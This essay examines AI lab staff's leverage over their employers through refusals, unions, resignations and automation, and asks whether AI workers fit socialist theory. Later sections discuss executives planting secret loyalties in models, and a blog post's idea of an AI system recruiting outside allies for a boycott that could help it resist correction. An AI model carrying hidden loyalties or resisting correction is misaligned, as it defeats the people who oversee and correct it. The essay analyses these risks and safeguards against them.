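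Even a well-drafted right of refusal might have little effect on military AI. Google could reassign the work, perhaps to someone in California, so refusals would cause serious delay only if many people with the same rare skill objected. It is also unclear what a researcher who improves Gemini could refuse. The same model may be used for homework help and military targeting, and the researcher may never learn about the military use. A right of refusal works best for someone asked to adapt a model for a particular customer. The independent ethics body could do more because it could examine a contract before anyone worked on it, but Google would have more reason to resist it because it could interfere with the company's choice of customers.

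### Unions as a safety measure

DeepMind's organisers mainly want to limit how armies and governments use AI. Many other AI staff worry more that future systems will escape human control and kill large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues cared more about this danger than about military contracts, and that this fear might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. The same person said that staff at Anthropic were unusually loyal to Dario Amodei, but that some had become interested in organising, partly because they worried about how the company's structure concentrates power.

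People who study AI risk had already discussed unions on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the debate about that risk takes place. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many AI researchers read, took up the idea in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. He argues mainly that AI companies depend on a small number of people whom they cannot easily replace, so these people could together demand precautions that no regulator or campaigner could secure.

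In the leverage formula, scarcity means a large c. DeepMind's organisers gave Steinhorn some evidence of scarcity. They said the personnel department worries a great deal about people leaving, the laboratory has had no layoffs for years, and methods change so quickly that a newcomer's training may be out of date by the time it is finished. Organisers have an obvious interest in believing this, but the pay that companies offer leading researchers also suggests scarcity.

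A union can be useful even to workers whose skills are scarce. Doctorow (2026), in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*, points out that tech workers had extraordinary power for decades, despite having hardly any unions, because each of them was so valuable to an employer. But they mostly used that power individually, to get better pay or a more interesting job. A researcher who demands a safer model takes a personal risk for everyone else's benefit. A union can spread that risk among its members and stop a company from buying off the most valuable objectors one by one.

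How much a union could win would depend on what its demands would cost the company. If each departure cost $5 million, leaving aside reputation and penalties, a $50 million programme of outside safety tests would be worth conceding if management expected more than 10 people to leave over it. For a delay costing $2 billion, management would have to expect more than 400 departures. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a safety union should begin with demands such as access for outside evaluators and protection for people who raise concerns, rather than a pause.

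Some workers within a company are also much scarcer than others. Tan and Redwine told Jacobin that tech workers in general have lost leverage, especially because of AI. This is consistent with Alexander's argument, which depends only on the scarcity of the people who build the strongest models. But it means that a union of all 5,300 people at Anthropic would have less power per member than a union of its leading researchers, who might hesitate to use their bargaining power on behalf of everyone else.

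Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. The 2024 strike by The New York Times' engineers casts doubt on this, since nothing important broke. A research strike would probably hurt an AI company in another way, by delaying its next model while competitors carried on. The harm could be serious, but only if the strike lasted for weeks.

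### Would the members want caution?

Staff who are hard to replace may have the power to demand precautions, but they may not want to, because many hold shares in the company they would be asking to slow down. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delay reduced their value by 5 per cent. If that employee would pay $50 million to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe, the delay would be worthwhile on purely selfish grounds only if it reduced the risk by at least one percentage point. That is a lot to expect from one delay at one company, especially if its rivals keep going.

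Someone who cares about other people's lives would accept a much smaller reduction. Wealth can also make people bolder, since an engineer who has already sold enough shares to retire can strike or resign at little personal risk. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever both acted against OpenAI's leadership although they had a lot of equity to lose. Neither was typical, which is why their decisions attracted so much attention. Equity probably makes it harder to assemble a majority for an expensive precaution, but it should not prevent a majority for cheap ones.

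Hiring is a more serious difficulty. A company can end up with an optimistic workforce without asking applicants about their fears, because people who think the work is reckless mostly do not apply, and those who change their minds later tend to leave. The petitions about pacing AI development and regulating the industry do suggest that many employees are cautious, though signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than going on strike. In Britain, these employees would need only a tenth of the staff to begin a claim for union recognition, but they would need a majority of the votes to win it.

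Another objection is that unions mainly look after their own members. Most union members pay dues to protect their pay and jobs, and a negotiator who could get a large pay rise by dropping a safety demand would be under pressure to do so. British law adds to the pressure by limiting compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. The Lucas stewards came up with their socially useful products while trying to save jobs.

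But DeepMind's campaign began with ethical demands, so the usual pattern is not inevitable. Members' interests can also coincide with the public's. Airline pilots' unions fight for limits on flying hours because fatigue makes pilots miserable and crashes more likely. AI staff could similarly demand enough time to test a model before its release, since rushed launches mean long nights for the staff who work on them. A union is most likely to persist with safety demands of this kind, because its members would feel the benefit at work.

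The hardest objection to answer is that a union might want to develop AI faster. It would have to follow its members, who may believe that their company is the most responsible one and should stay ahead, or that growth protects their jobs. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff acted together against a board that thought it was defending safety, and a strong union there would probably have fought for Altman's return. If a government ordered a pause, a union of AI researchers could lobby effectively against it, much as defence unions have opposed cuts in weapons spending.

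Supporters of the idea could respond by proposing a minority union or an association for people who already favour caution. It would not have to win over the optimists, and it could recruit across several companies, making it harder for a rival to benefit from one company's restraint. But its influence would depend entirely on whether management believed its members would leave or stop work.

A union would therefore give staff a way to act on the views they already hold. It could help them secure more caution at a laboratory where most of them want it. If most do not, safety advocates would first have to persuade their colleagues, and forming a recognised union before then might strengthen their opponents.

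### Quitting or staying

All these proposals assume that worried employees keep their jobs, but many people who fear a catastrophe think they should resign. The strategy of resigning and warning the public is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander criticised it in *Against SURA*, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects to people who advocate only or almost only SURA.

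Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI almost daily, thinks the burden of proof lies with those who stay. He argues that if your work might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop and tell others to stop, and that you need "a damn good reason" to continue. He regards building such a thing as wrong whatever the consequences. He also thinks quitting works, because people who leave and raise the alarm can change public opinion, while those who stay and advance the technology use up time that others need to make it safe. Still, he thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

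The best recent evidence that quitting can be effective is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, in September 2026. Coxon feared that an AI able to improve itself had a real chance of causing human extinction. News of his resignation reached far more people than most petitions do. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who had followed the subject for years, at first thought little of the news, but in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) he recounts how it became a "huge national story" in the wake of the Hugging Face break-in.

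The timing helped a great deal, though, because the break-in had already made the danger seem real. Newspapers will probably take less interest in the tenth such resignation than in the first. Publicity is also not the same as a check on a company, and after Liguori resigned, the colleagues who petitioned Google were ones who had stayed.

Resignations also affect the balance of opinion among staff. Suppose that 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff would vote for strong safety demands, and 100 of them quit. If the company replaces them and only 10 of the newcomers share their concern, support falls from 30 per cent to 21. The laboratory loses some skill and suffers some embarrassment, but any later union would have fewer votes for caution. Supporters of SURA can answer that those 100 people are no longer speeding up the work, and that votes in a union that does not yet exist matter very little.

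One risk of staying is that employees who are waiting for the right moment to use their influence can always find a reason to wait longer, while their shares vest and the models improve. The argument for staying is convincing only if they have a specific goal, such as a ballot within the next year or a seat in a safety review, or have decided what act by the company would make them leave.

Unionizing and resigning also depend on each other. A union has little power if its members would never quit, and a single resignation harms a company much less than a hundred on the same day. Employees could combine the two by signing a confidential pledge to leave if the company crossed a stated line. The pledge would take effect only once, say, 200 colleagues had signed. Nobody would have to go first, and worried employees could stay until they knew that leaving would hurt the company. The OpenAI letter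 of 2023 worked in a similar way, but its signers had jobs waiting for them at Microsoft. People who leave because they think the work is too dangerous could hardly accept the same job at a competitor.

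## Whether staff keep their leverage as AI does the research

A pledge by 200 researchers to leave together puts pressure on a company only while it needs those researchers. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If an employer can give a refused task to a machine, it doesn't have to persuade the person who refused or find someone else. English employers used the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, in much the same way against spinners who revolted. Layoffs since 2022 had already weakened the leverage of most tech workers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also weaken the leverage of the scarce researchers on whom Scott Alexander's case for a union depends.

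### How much research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46 per cent of those that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75 per cent of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

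Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the year. Agents also needed a lot of help on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

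Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. To "lead" a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

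In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check which human tasks still hold up the work and would give staff leverage.

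### Why a share of tasks is not a share of leverage

Agents' ability to do 46 per cent of the tasks doesn't reduce staff's power by the same share. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the rate is probably lower for other tasks. Tasks also differ in whether a project can survive without them. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced.

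OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team. This is closer to a measure of substitution, though respondents did not actually have to give anyone up. They may also have imagined losing the colleagues they could most easily spare. Managers can choose those people in a layoff, but in a walkout the staff decide who leaves, and that might include the only person who understands the inference code.

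Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how much faster coding can help if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and neither half is any use without the other. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the rest and would produce at most twice as much. In general, if agents take over a share s of the working time, output can rise by a factor of at most

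1 / (1 − s)

In this model, each hour of human work supports up to twice as much output as before when agents do half of the work, and up to ten times as much when they do nine-tenths. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions. If the model is roughly right, though, automation can make losing any of the remaining people more damaging.

Staff leverage also depends on how soon a walkout would cause problems. Liguori argues that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, but agents are now good at some of that work. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs. Attendance also fell in 2026 at the advice sessions that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. A company could probably keep a training run going through a short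 strike more easily than a year earlier. It might still struggle if its inference engineers walked out and something they maintained then broke.

Faster progress can also increase staff leverage, because a strike that completely stops the work does more damage. If a laboratory is advancing twice as fast as before, it loses about two months of progress at the old rate in a one-month halt. However, AI agents make such a strike harder to achieve.

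### Substitutes and bottlenecks

In the rough formula for leverage, management gives way when n × c + r > V + p. Suppose a laboratory has 400 research staff and a project worth $100 million (V), and each departure costs it $2 million (c). Ignoring damage to reputation (r) and penalties (p), management gives way once it expects more than 50 people (n) to leave.

If agents can immediately take over three-quarters of a departing researcher's work, the cost of each departure falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to 200 people, half the staff. If agents can take over 95 per cent, each departure costs $100,000 and more than 1,000 people would have to leave. The laboratory has only 400 staff, so they could not win even if all of them resigned.

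This assumes that agents replace everyone equally well. Suppose instead that 20 of the 400 make decisions that agents handle badly, such as which large training run to start and whether to trust its results, and that agents can do almost all the work of the other 380. All of the output now depends on the 20, so the cost of losing one rises to $10 million.

| | People | Cost of losing each, before agents | Cost of losing each, with agents | Cost if all leave, with agents |
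|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck staff | 20 | $2 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| Everyone else | 380 | $2 million | $100,000 | $38 million |
| Whole laboratory | 400 | $2 million | $595,000 on average | $238 million |

Losing all 400 staff before there were agents would have cost the company $800 million, so the staff as a whole have lost about 70 per cent of their leverage. But 11 of the 20 could now stop the project by resigning, which the other 380 could not do even if they all left. The 380 could still help, because seven of the 20 would be enough to stop the project if all 380 left with them.

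Eleven people can agree on a plan much more easily than 51, but they are also cheaper to buy off. If nobody else was going to leave, the company could save the project by paying ten of the 20 a retention bonus of $5 million each, or $50 million in total. These staff are likely to be senior, with a lot of equity and close ties to the executives they would have to oppose. Some may count as managers, whom American labour law does not protect. Automation could make many disputes depend on senior individuals, as Alex Turner's plan at Google depended on whether Jeff Dean would threaten to leave.

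It is also uncertain how long any human bottleneck will last. OpenAI's interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Even if staff can stop a project, the company may use its computers for another. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. No staff had refused to work on Astra, but a successful refusal could have the same result. A company that can reuse its computers loses less by dropping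 a project, so management might give way sooner, but the staff would gain little if the replacement was just as objectionable.

### Automation and the risk of a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar argument about political power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and a workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this safeguard, because a leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might then achieve nothing. Human supporters of the coup could also lose their influence, since the new ruler could replace them too.

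Within an AI company, they worry most about secret loyalties. An executive might tell AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, until armies and governments were using models that served that executive. Today this would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. If AI systems did the work, there might be no human witnesses. If only three people knew, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of any report would be about 3 per cent.

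All this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when *AI-Enabled Coups* was published in April 2025. Agents that fail most complex inference tasks cannot yet replace a company's whole staff, let alone an army. Davidson and colleagues want the safeguards in place before AI can do so, because a leader who already had such AI would have less reason to accept limits.

They recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and into government contracts. Developers should also audit models for secret loyalties by examining the training data and code as well as the finished model, and have security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering. They should publish how they use their computing power and share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments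 should require all this and build enough expertise to check it. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Another recommendation, that armed forces buy AI from several providers, conflicts with the aims of workers who want to block military contracts. An army that depends on one supplier's models is vulnerable to a secret loyalty in them, so having several suppliers is safer. But the more suppliers an army has, the less it is affected if one supplier's staff refuse to do military work. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon decided never again to rely on a single provider. That decision may have reduced the risk from secret loyalties while weakening workers' leverage.

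Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They expect some, such as government oversight, to survive because one person cannot cancel them. Staff who can still refuse work could help get the safeguards adopted, but the safeguards are meant to keep working after staff lose that power.

### Bargaining before the leverage goes

Organisers can reply that if staff are losing leverage, they should use it soon. Suppose a walkout would cost a company $400 million today, and AI agents halve that figure every year. Staff could win a safety measure costing the company $150 million now or in a year, when a walkout would still cost $200 million. In two years a walkout would cost only $100 million, less than the measure, so threatening one would no longer be enough to win it.

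Management can make the same calculation. A company that expects to need fewer people in two years has good reason to keep negotiating until then, or to make promises it can withdraw later, such as Google's pledge on weapons. Bargaining early therefore helps only if staff win something that will last after they can no longer threaten to leave.

Many of the demands in recent disputes would not pass that test. A contractual right to refuse military work protects an engineer only while the company employs them, and it doesn't stop the company from giving the work to an AI agent. Union recognition can last for years, but a union weakens as its bargaining unit shrinks. Access for outside evaluators is more durable if the company cannot easily revoke it, because the evaluators need not depend on the staff who demanded it. Legislation is more durable still, though researchers have much less leverage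 over Congress than over their employers.

Organising might also encourage a company to automate faster. This effect would probably be small, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to automate research, but a union drive could influence which jobs they automate first.

### Refusal by AI systems

If agents take over the work, they might also refuse some of the requests that staff would have refused. Davidson and colleagues suggest a limited version, in which AI systems doing research would refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Such a rule could be more reliable than human conscience in one respect, because every copy of a model would follow it without fear of dismissal. But the company writes the rule and can remove it by retraining the model. In one of their scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits on a model that will replace senior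 engineers, and management refuses because the limits would reduce productivity. The model then obeys any legal instruction, including ones that could later make a coup possible.

The blog post *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) considers whether AI systems could act more like workers and bargain with their developer. It concludes that they would have little leverage even if they were as important to the company as its human staff, because the company could restore an earlier copy of any model that refused. This means c in the leverage formula would be close to zero. The systems would also struggle to organise, since they have little ability to make their goals last and no obvious way to reach one another outside the company's control.

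The post suggests that an AI might do better by finding human allies. For example, if someone at the company lied to it, it could persuade a few well-known bloggers to call for a boycott. That would put pressure on the company through its reputation, as Kenyan data workers did when they could not win by stopping work. The post leaves open whether people should support such a boycott, because it might restrain a reckless chief executive but could also help an AI resist having its flaws corrected. If a boycott worked once, companies would probably train later models to be more subservient.

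That danger is a good reason to prefer a short list of forbidden acts to a general freedom to refuse. Outsiders can read a published rule against secret loyalties and, if they have access to the model, test whether the model follows it. They would find it much harder to predict what an AI with broad discretion might refuse. But a short list cannot replace everything that staff do. Google employees objected to Project Maven even though it was legal and broke no company rule, and a model that refuses only listed acts would have done the work.

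## Whether AI workers are the agent socialist theory expects

Workers who stop a contract have acted as a check on their employer, but socialist theory expects far more of a historical agent. Anyone who thinks AI workers could play that part has to defend five premises, one for each of the tests drawn from Marx and Cohen:

1. AI workers can halt production on which their employers, or society, depend.
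2. Their interests oppose their employers' and match those of most people.
3. AI staff and data workers form one group.
4. They can build organisations that last.
5. They want to change who controls AI, and not only to veto some contracts.

Most of the writers discussed below defend or attack part of the argument, but none defends all of it. Its weakness is easy to miss because "AI workers" can mean different people in different premises. The first premise is most plausible for a few scarce researchers and the second for data workers, so the argument depends heavily on the third.

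### Halting production

Scarcity is the best support for the first premise. *The Proletarianization of Data Science* (2022), a chapter by James Steinhoff, who studies how companies organise AI work, describes data scientists' labour as a scarce commodity for which employers compete. Ben Tarnoff's essay *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* (May 2020) argues that such workers can put pressure on a company by showing discontent, without stopping work, because managers at the top technology firms fear that bad morale will drive skilled staff away.

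Steinhoff nevertheless doubts that skill will protect these workers for long. In DigiLabour's *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, an interview from October 2021, he explains that employers are splitting up data scientists' work, giving the routine parts to cheaper analysts and automating others with tools that data scientists built. Managers once had to understand a job before they could automate it. They watched skilled people, wrote down each step, gave the steps to cheaper workers and perhaps built a machine to do some of them. Skills that nobody could write down were fairly safe, and one engineer described machine learning to Steinhoff as a "dark art". But software can now generate many designs for a neural network, test them and keep the best, without anyone first describing how an expert would choose. Steinhoff calls this "synthetic automation". He gave the interview a year before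 ChatGPT appeared, and today's research agents do far more than the tools he had in mind.

In DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, a 2019 interview, the media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford warned people who hope AI will free humans from capital that the result may instead be that "capital becomes free from the human". He was partly criticising himself, because he had once hoped that workers could turn computer networks to their own ends. His warning was about the long term, since he still regarded AI with human-level intelligence as science fiction. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) call AI on its present course "an ultimate weapon for capital" and think only a communist revolution could avert that outcome. If they are right, workers have to act before such AI is finished, and those best placed to stop it are employed to build it.

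Companies can also protect contracts from worker protests in advance. According to *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, some contracts now have clauses that prohibit cancellation in response to pressure from workers.

At present, some AI staff can probably delay their company's next model, which gives them power over that employer. They could not bring society to a halt, because models already in use would keep running. The people who could switch those models off fastest probably work in data centres and power stations, and the argument's definition of AI workers excludes them.

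### Well paid, but not in charge

High pay is the obvious reason to doubt the second premise. Third Bit's *Control and Alternatives* notes that well-paid people have less to gain from collective bargaining and more to lose from a conflict. Sydney Reis, in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, calls AI researchers and engineers "a relatively privileged group". Reis values their influence because states depend on powerful AI companies and so have little reason to restrain them, which leaves the people who design the systems as one of the few remaining sources of restraint. This is a reason to want AI staff to act, but it does not make them part of the working class.

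Many Marxists reply that class depends on control rather than income. Gnisa (2025), in *Tech workers as producers of technology in digital capitalism*, reviews several such theories, including Erik Olin Wright's. On these theories, workers become more proletarian when control passes from them to the owners, so an engineer who keeps a $400,000 salary but loses all say over what to build has moved towards the working class. Tarnoff applies similar reasoning to Google. Its engineers had freedom in their daily work and sometimes a valuable stake in the company, but executives decided what to invest in and what to make. An organiser of the campaign against Project Maven told him that people with good jobs at Google are "still workers, not owners".

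In *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, Tan and Redwine (2026) defend the same view and trace it to the Tech Workers Coalition, which a cafeteria worker and a software engineer founded in 2014. The founders deliberately popularised the term "tech worker" when most people in the industry would have found it almost contradictory. Events since 2022 have made the term easier to accept. Redwine and Tan (2026) describe in *Against Tech Oligarchy* how employers replaced the good jobs of the 2010s with repeated layoffs and harsher management, a change that Marxists would call proletarianisation. In *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released*, Dash (2026) stresses that AI had not taken over those workers' jobs.

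It is less clear that worse conditions produced the movement. Doctorow (2024) credits them with "an unprecedented wave of worker activism", but Tan had earlier found that the industry's downturn did not cause the turn to labour organising. Conditions have also changed unevenly. Companies have laid off many ordinary engineers while offering leading AI researchers enormous sums to stay, so the people with the most power over AI have probably become the least proletarian.

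The definition by control also creates a difficulty. Gnisa explains that, for the Marxist economist Guglielmo Carchedi, technical staff have the two functions of helping to make useful things and helping management to control other workers. An engineer who writes software to time warehouse staff is performing the second function. Other theorists add that experts often get their knowledge from the people they displace. Programmers of automatic machine tools, for example, took over a task that skilled lathe operators had done by hand.

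AI can repeat this on a much larger scale. *The Future of Tech Labor* describes a data analyst who lost interesting work and had to label data for systems meant to automate the same job. The analyst then learned that hundreds of fellow labellers in India had been dismissed because managers thought the AI no longer needed them. AI staff often have disputes with their employers, but they also earn their living from a product that many other workers have good reason to fear, so they may not want what most people want.

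### An engineer's shares

Share ownership gives AI staff a direct interest in their employer's success. Tarnoff notes that electronics firms in what became Silicon Valley brought in stock options and staff cafeterias in the 1930s and 1940s, explicitly to keep unions out.

Suppose an AI company delays a model by six months for safety tests, and the company's value falls by 10 per cent. The table compares three people who contributed to the model. The figures for the first two are invented, and the third earns roughly what Sama's junior labellers earned for their work on ChatGPT's filter.

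| | Senior engineer | Recent hire | Labeller in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, before and after | $400,000 | $250,000 | $2,900 |
| Shares before the delay | $5 million | $200,000 | None |
| Shares after the delay | $4.5 million | $180,000 | None |
| Loss | $500,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Loss in months of salary | 15 | About 1 | 0 |

A senior engineer might earn $400,000 a year and hold $5 million in company shares. If the shares normally gain 20 per cent a year, they bring in $1 million, two and a half times the salary, so this engineer depends more on the company's growth than on wages. If the shares instead lost $500,000 in value and a union won the engineer a 10 per cent pay rise, the extra $40,000 a year would take twelve and a half years to make up the loss.

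Marxists who define class by control can answer that $5 million is a thousandth of one per cent of a company worth $500 billion. A stake that small gives the engineer no power over investment, and many OpenAI employees held equity without any vote on who ran the company. This is a good argument that the engineer is not a capitalist, but it does not defend the second premise, which is about what AI workers stand to gain or lose. If a government took over the company without compensation, this engineer would lose $5 million.

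The example has limits. The recent hire loses only about a month's pay, and Tarnoff points out that many start-up employees work long hours for equity that ends up worthless. The labeller owns no shares but could lose work if the delay reduces the demand for labels. Shareholders can also have a selfish reason for caution. If an accident would halve the company's value, the delay is worth its cost to them once it cuts the chance of that accident by 20 percentage points. Someone without shares who might be hurt in the accident would want the tests even if they reduced the risk by much less. Engineers who own shares can therefore still have reason to care about safety, but the danger must be greater before a delay is in their interest.

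### One group or two

Supporters of the third premise can point to a campaign at Facebook in 2017. Cafeteria staff, who worked for a contractor, wanted to join the union Unite Here. Members of the Tech Workers Coalition, some of them Facebook engineers, helped by handing out bilingual flyers, asking awkward questions at company meetings and getting union organisers into the main campus as their guests. They also promised to confront Facebook if the contractor retaliated. Tan and Redwine report that 500 workers had joined by June and that the cafeteria staff won their union a month later.

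The campaign changed some of the engineers too. One Facebook employee told Tarnoff that he had absorbed the industry's hostility to unions from investors' writings, and that the campaign "opened my eyes". He later applied what he had learned about finding points of leverage to his own campaigns. Meredith Whittaker, an organiser who left Google in 2019, gave engineers a more selfish reason for solidarity, predicting that everyone at Google below upper management would soon be a contractor. In March 2019, the company already had 121,000 temporary and contract workers, compared with 102,000 full-time employees.

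But the Facebook engineers and cafeteria staff worked in the same place, whereas AI staff seldom meet the people who label their data. An older study by Chris Smith, which Gnisa summarises, suggests that such contact matters a great deal. Smith studied engineers at the British Aerospace site in Bristol that worked on Concorde. Design engineers in separate offices tended to look down on manual work and saw manual workers as a source of errors. Programmers who talked to machine operators every day learned to value the operators' experience, and some came to question the strict division between planning and doing. If the finding carries over to AI, the long contracting chain limits AI staff's sympathy for data labellers as well as keeping the labellers' wages low.

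Differences in pay and security make it harder for workers to agree on a common programme. A former union organiser in *The Future of Tech Labor* asked what solidarity across such different conditions would "actually mean or look like". André Gorz feared a lasting split between "elite waged workers" and a mass of unemployed and casual workers, according to Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work*. Reis deliberately limits the term "AI workers" to researchers and engineers, while acknowledging the hidden labour of people who label data and moderate content. That definition is sensible for a paper about influence, but a socialist who used it would leave out most of the workers with an obvious grievance.

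The interests of AI staff and data workers also sometimes conflict. Engineers who teach a model to rate other models' answers are putting raters out of work. For now the two are better described as separate groups, with some members of the better-paid one willing to help the other. Cohen expected this when he argued that his Boeing technician would have to respond to a moral appeal.

### Organisations that last

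The Tech Workers Coalition is evidence that organisers can keep a network going between disputes. It grew from the San Francisco Bay Area to several other American cities, Berlin and Bangalore, and thousands of people joined its Slack workspace. Tan first met like-minded Microsoft colleagues there, because the company had few internal channels for discussing politics. DeepMind's organisers are seeking a recognised union, which would be more durable than a network.

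People who can easily leave have little reason to spend years building a union, so a worse job market may help organising. One customer support worker in *The Future of Tech Labor* had often heard colleagues decline to take part because they were already looking for another job. "But where are you going to go?" the worker wanted to ask them. Tech workers in research that Samuel So described to UW News (2025) often found their jobs unfulfilling but planned to stay in the industry. The layoffs that made engineers easier to replace may therefore have made some of them readier to organise. This weakens the argument, because workers become more motivated to organise as they lose the power to halt production.

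Many tech workers still think of their careers as individual projects. The sociologist Robert Dorschel interviewed 52 data scientists and designers in the United States and Germany. *The Revolution Will Not Be Digitized* (Mandl, 2026), a review of Dorschel's book, reports that most held progressive or more left-wing views and many favoured unions, but few said they had done much to act on those views. Dorschel found some protests and new unions, but concluded that the typical interviewee remained "firmly anchored in an individualist" way of acting. The study did not focus on workers at leading AI laboratories, and interviews can fail to predict how people will behave once their colleagues begin to act.

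The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, offers a more hopeful comparison with American industry in the 1930s. Unions had mostly failed for decades to organise car and steel workers, and then suddenly made huge gains. Past failure therefore does not prove that later attempts will fail. But those workers could stop a whole factory by stopping one part of it, and few software engineers can do anything similar. AI staff may also have less time. Redwine expects union recognition at the largest cloud companies to take a decade or more, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

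### From a veto to control

Tarnoff gives the best defence of the fifth premise. He argues that campaigns on subjects as different as harassment, drones and climate change share a demand for more control. Amazon employees wanted to help decide what the company builds and to have "a say in how it is used". The Google walkout's organisers wanted an employee on the board. Several campaigns also criticised the pursuit of profit, which suggests that at least some organisers connected particular contracts to the way companies are run.

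Giving engineers more control is different from giving the public control. Gnisa recounts that the technicians Serge Mallet studied in the 1950s at Thomson-Houston, a French electronics firm, went on strike to make the company stop producing household appliances, which they thought had a poor future in the market. In effect, they wanted to run the business better than its managers did. Professions have also often gained influence by keeping other people out. In the United States, Germany and France, engineers used formal degrees to exclude skilled workers who had learned on the job from the higher technical posts. A laboratory run by its researchers might be more careful than one run by its investors, but it could still give data workers and the public no vote.

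Most demands by AI staff have been narrower than either. The Maven signers wanted Google out of warfare, and the employees who supported Anthropic's limits wanted two uses of AI ruled out. The thousand who petitioned the American government in July 2026 asked for regulation, which would not change who owns the companies. Dyer-Witheford lists seven kinds of struggle over AI, including protests by high-tech workers, and notes that none of them necessarily makes opposition to capital-driven AI its central demand. Of the five premises, this one is the least supported by AI workers' demands so far.

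Tarnoff can reply that people's aims are not fixed in advance. He follows the political scientist Adam Przeworski in holding that struggles make and remake classes. Some of the Maven organisers' colleagues had never considered that their values might differ from management's until management resisted them. Marx likewise expected workers to learn what they wanted by fighting for something smaller.

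Tarnoff cautions that a political idea lasts only if it fits people's economic situation, and that an engineer's situation fits two opposite ideas. An engineer with no say over products but a growing block of shares can as easily believe "I am a partner in this firm" as "I am a worker". Campaigns determine which belief prevails, but the other can return after a promotion or a good year. This is why Tarnoff calls the militancy of a software engineer "a fragile thing". It also makes it less surprising that nearly all OpenAI employees signed the letter while a share sale was pending.

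### The hope in a few cautious insiders

Longtermists think that protecting the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks, and many of them fear that AI could destroy humanity or leave a few people permanently in power. Some have similarly hoped that a few careful people in the right posts, such as directors, heads of safety teams or leading researchers, could prevent either outcome from inside the companies. Alex Turner applied the same reasoning to surveillance and weapons when he tried to persuade Jeff Dean to use his position at Google.

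Some longtermists, like socialists, think certain people inside a system can do what outsiders can't. Both groups have to hope that these insiders will not adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to restrain. A safety researcher whose shares are all in one company and whose friends all work there faces much the same temptation as a union official who becomes too friendly with management.

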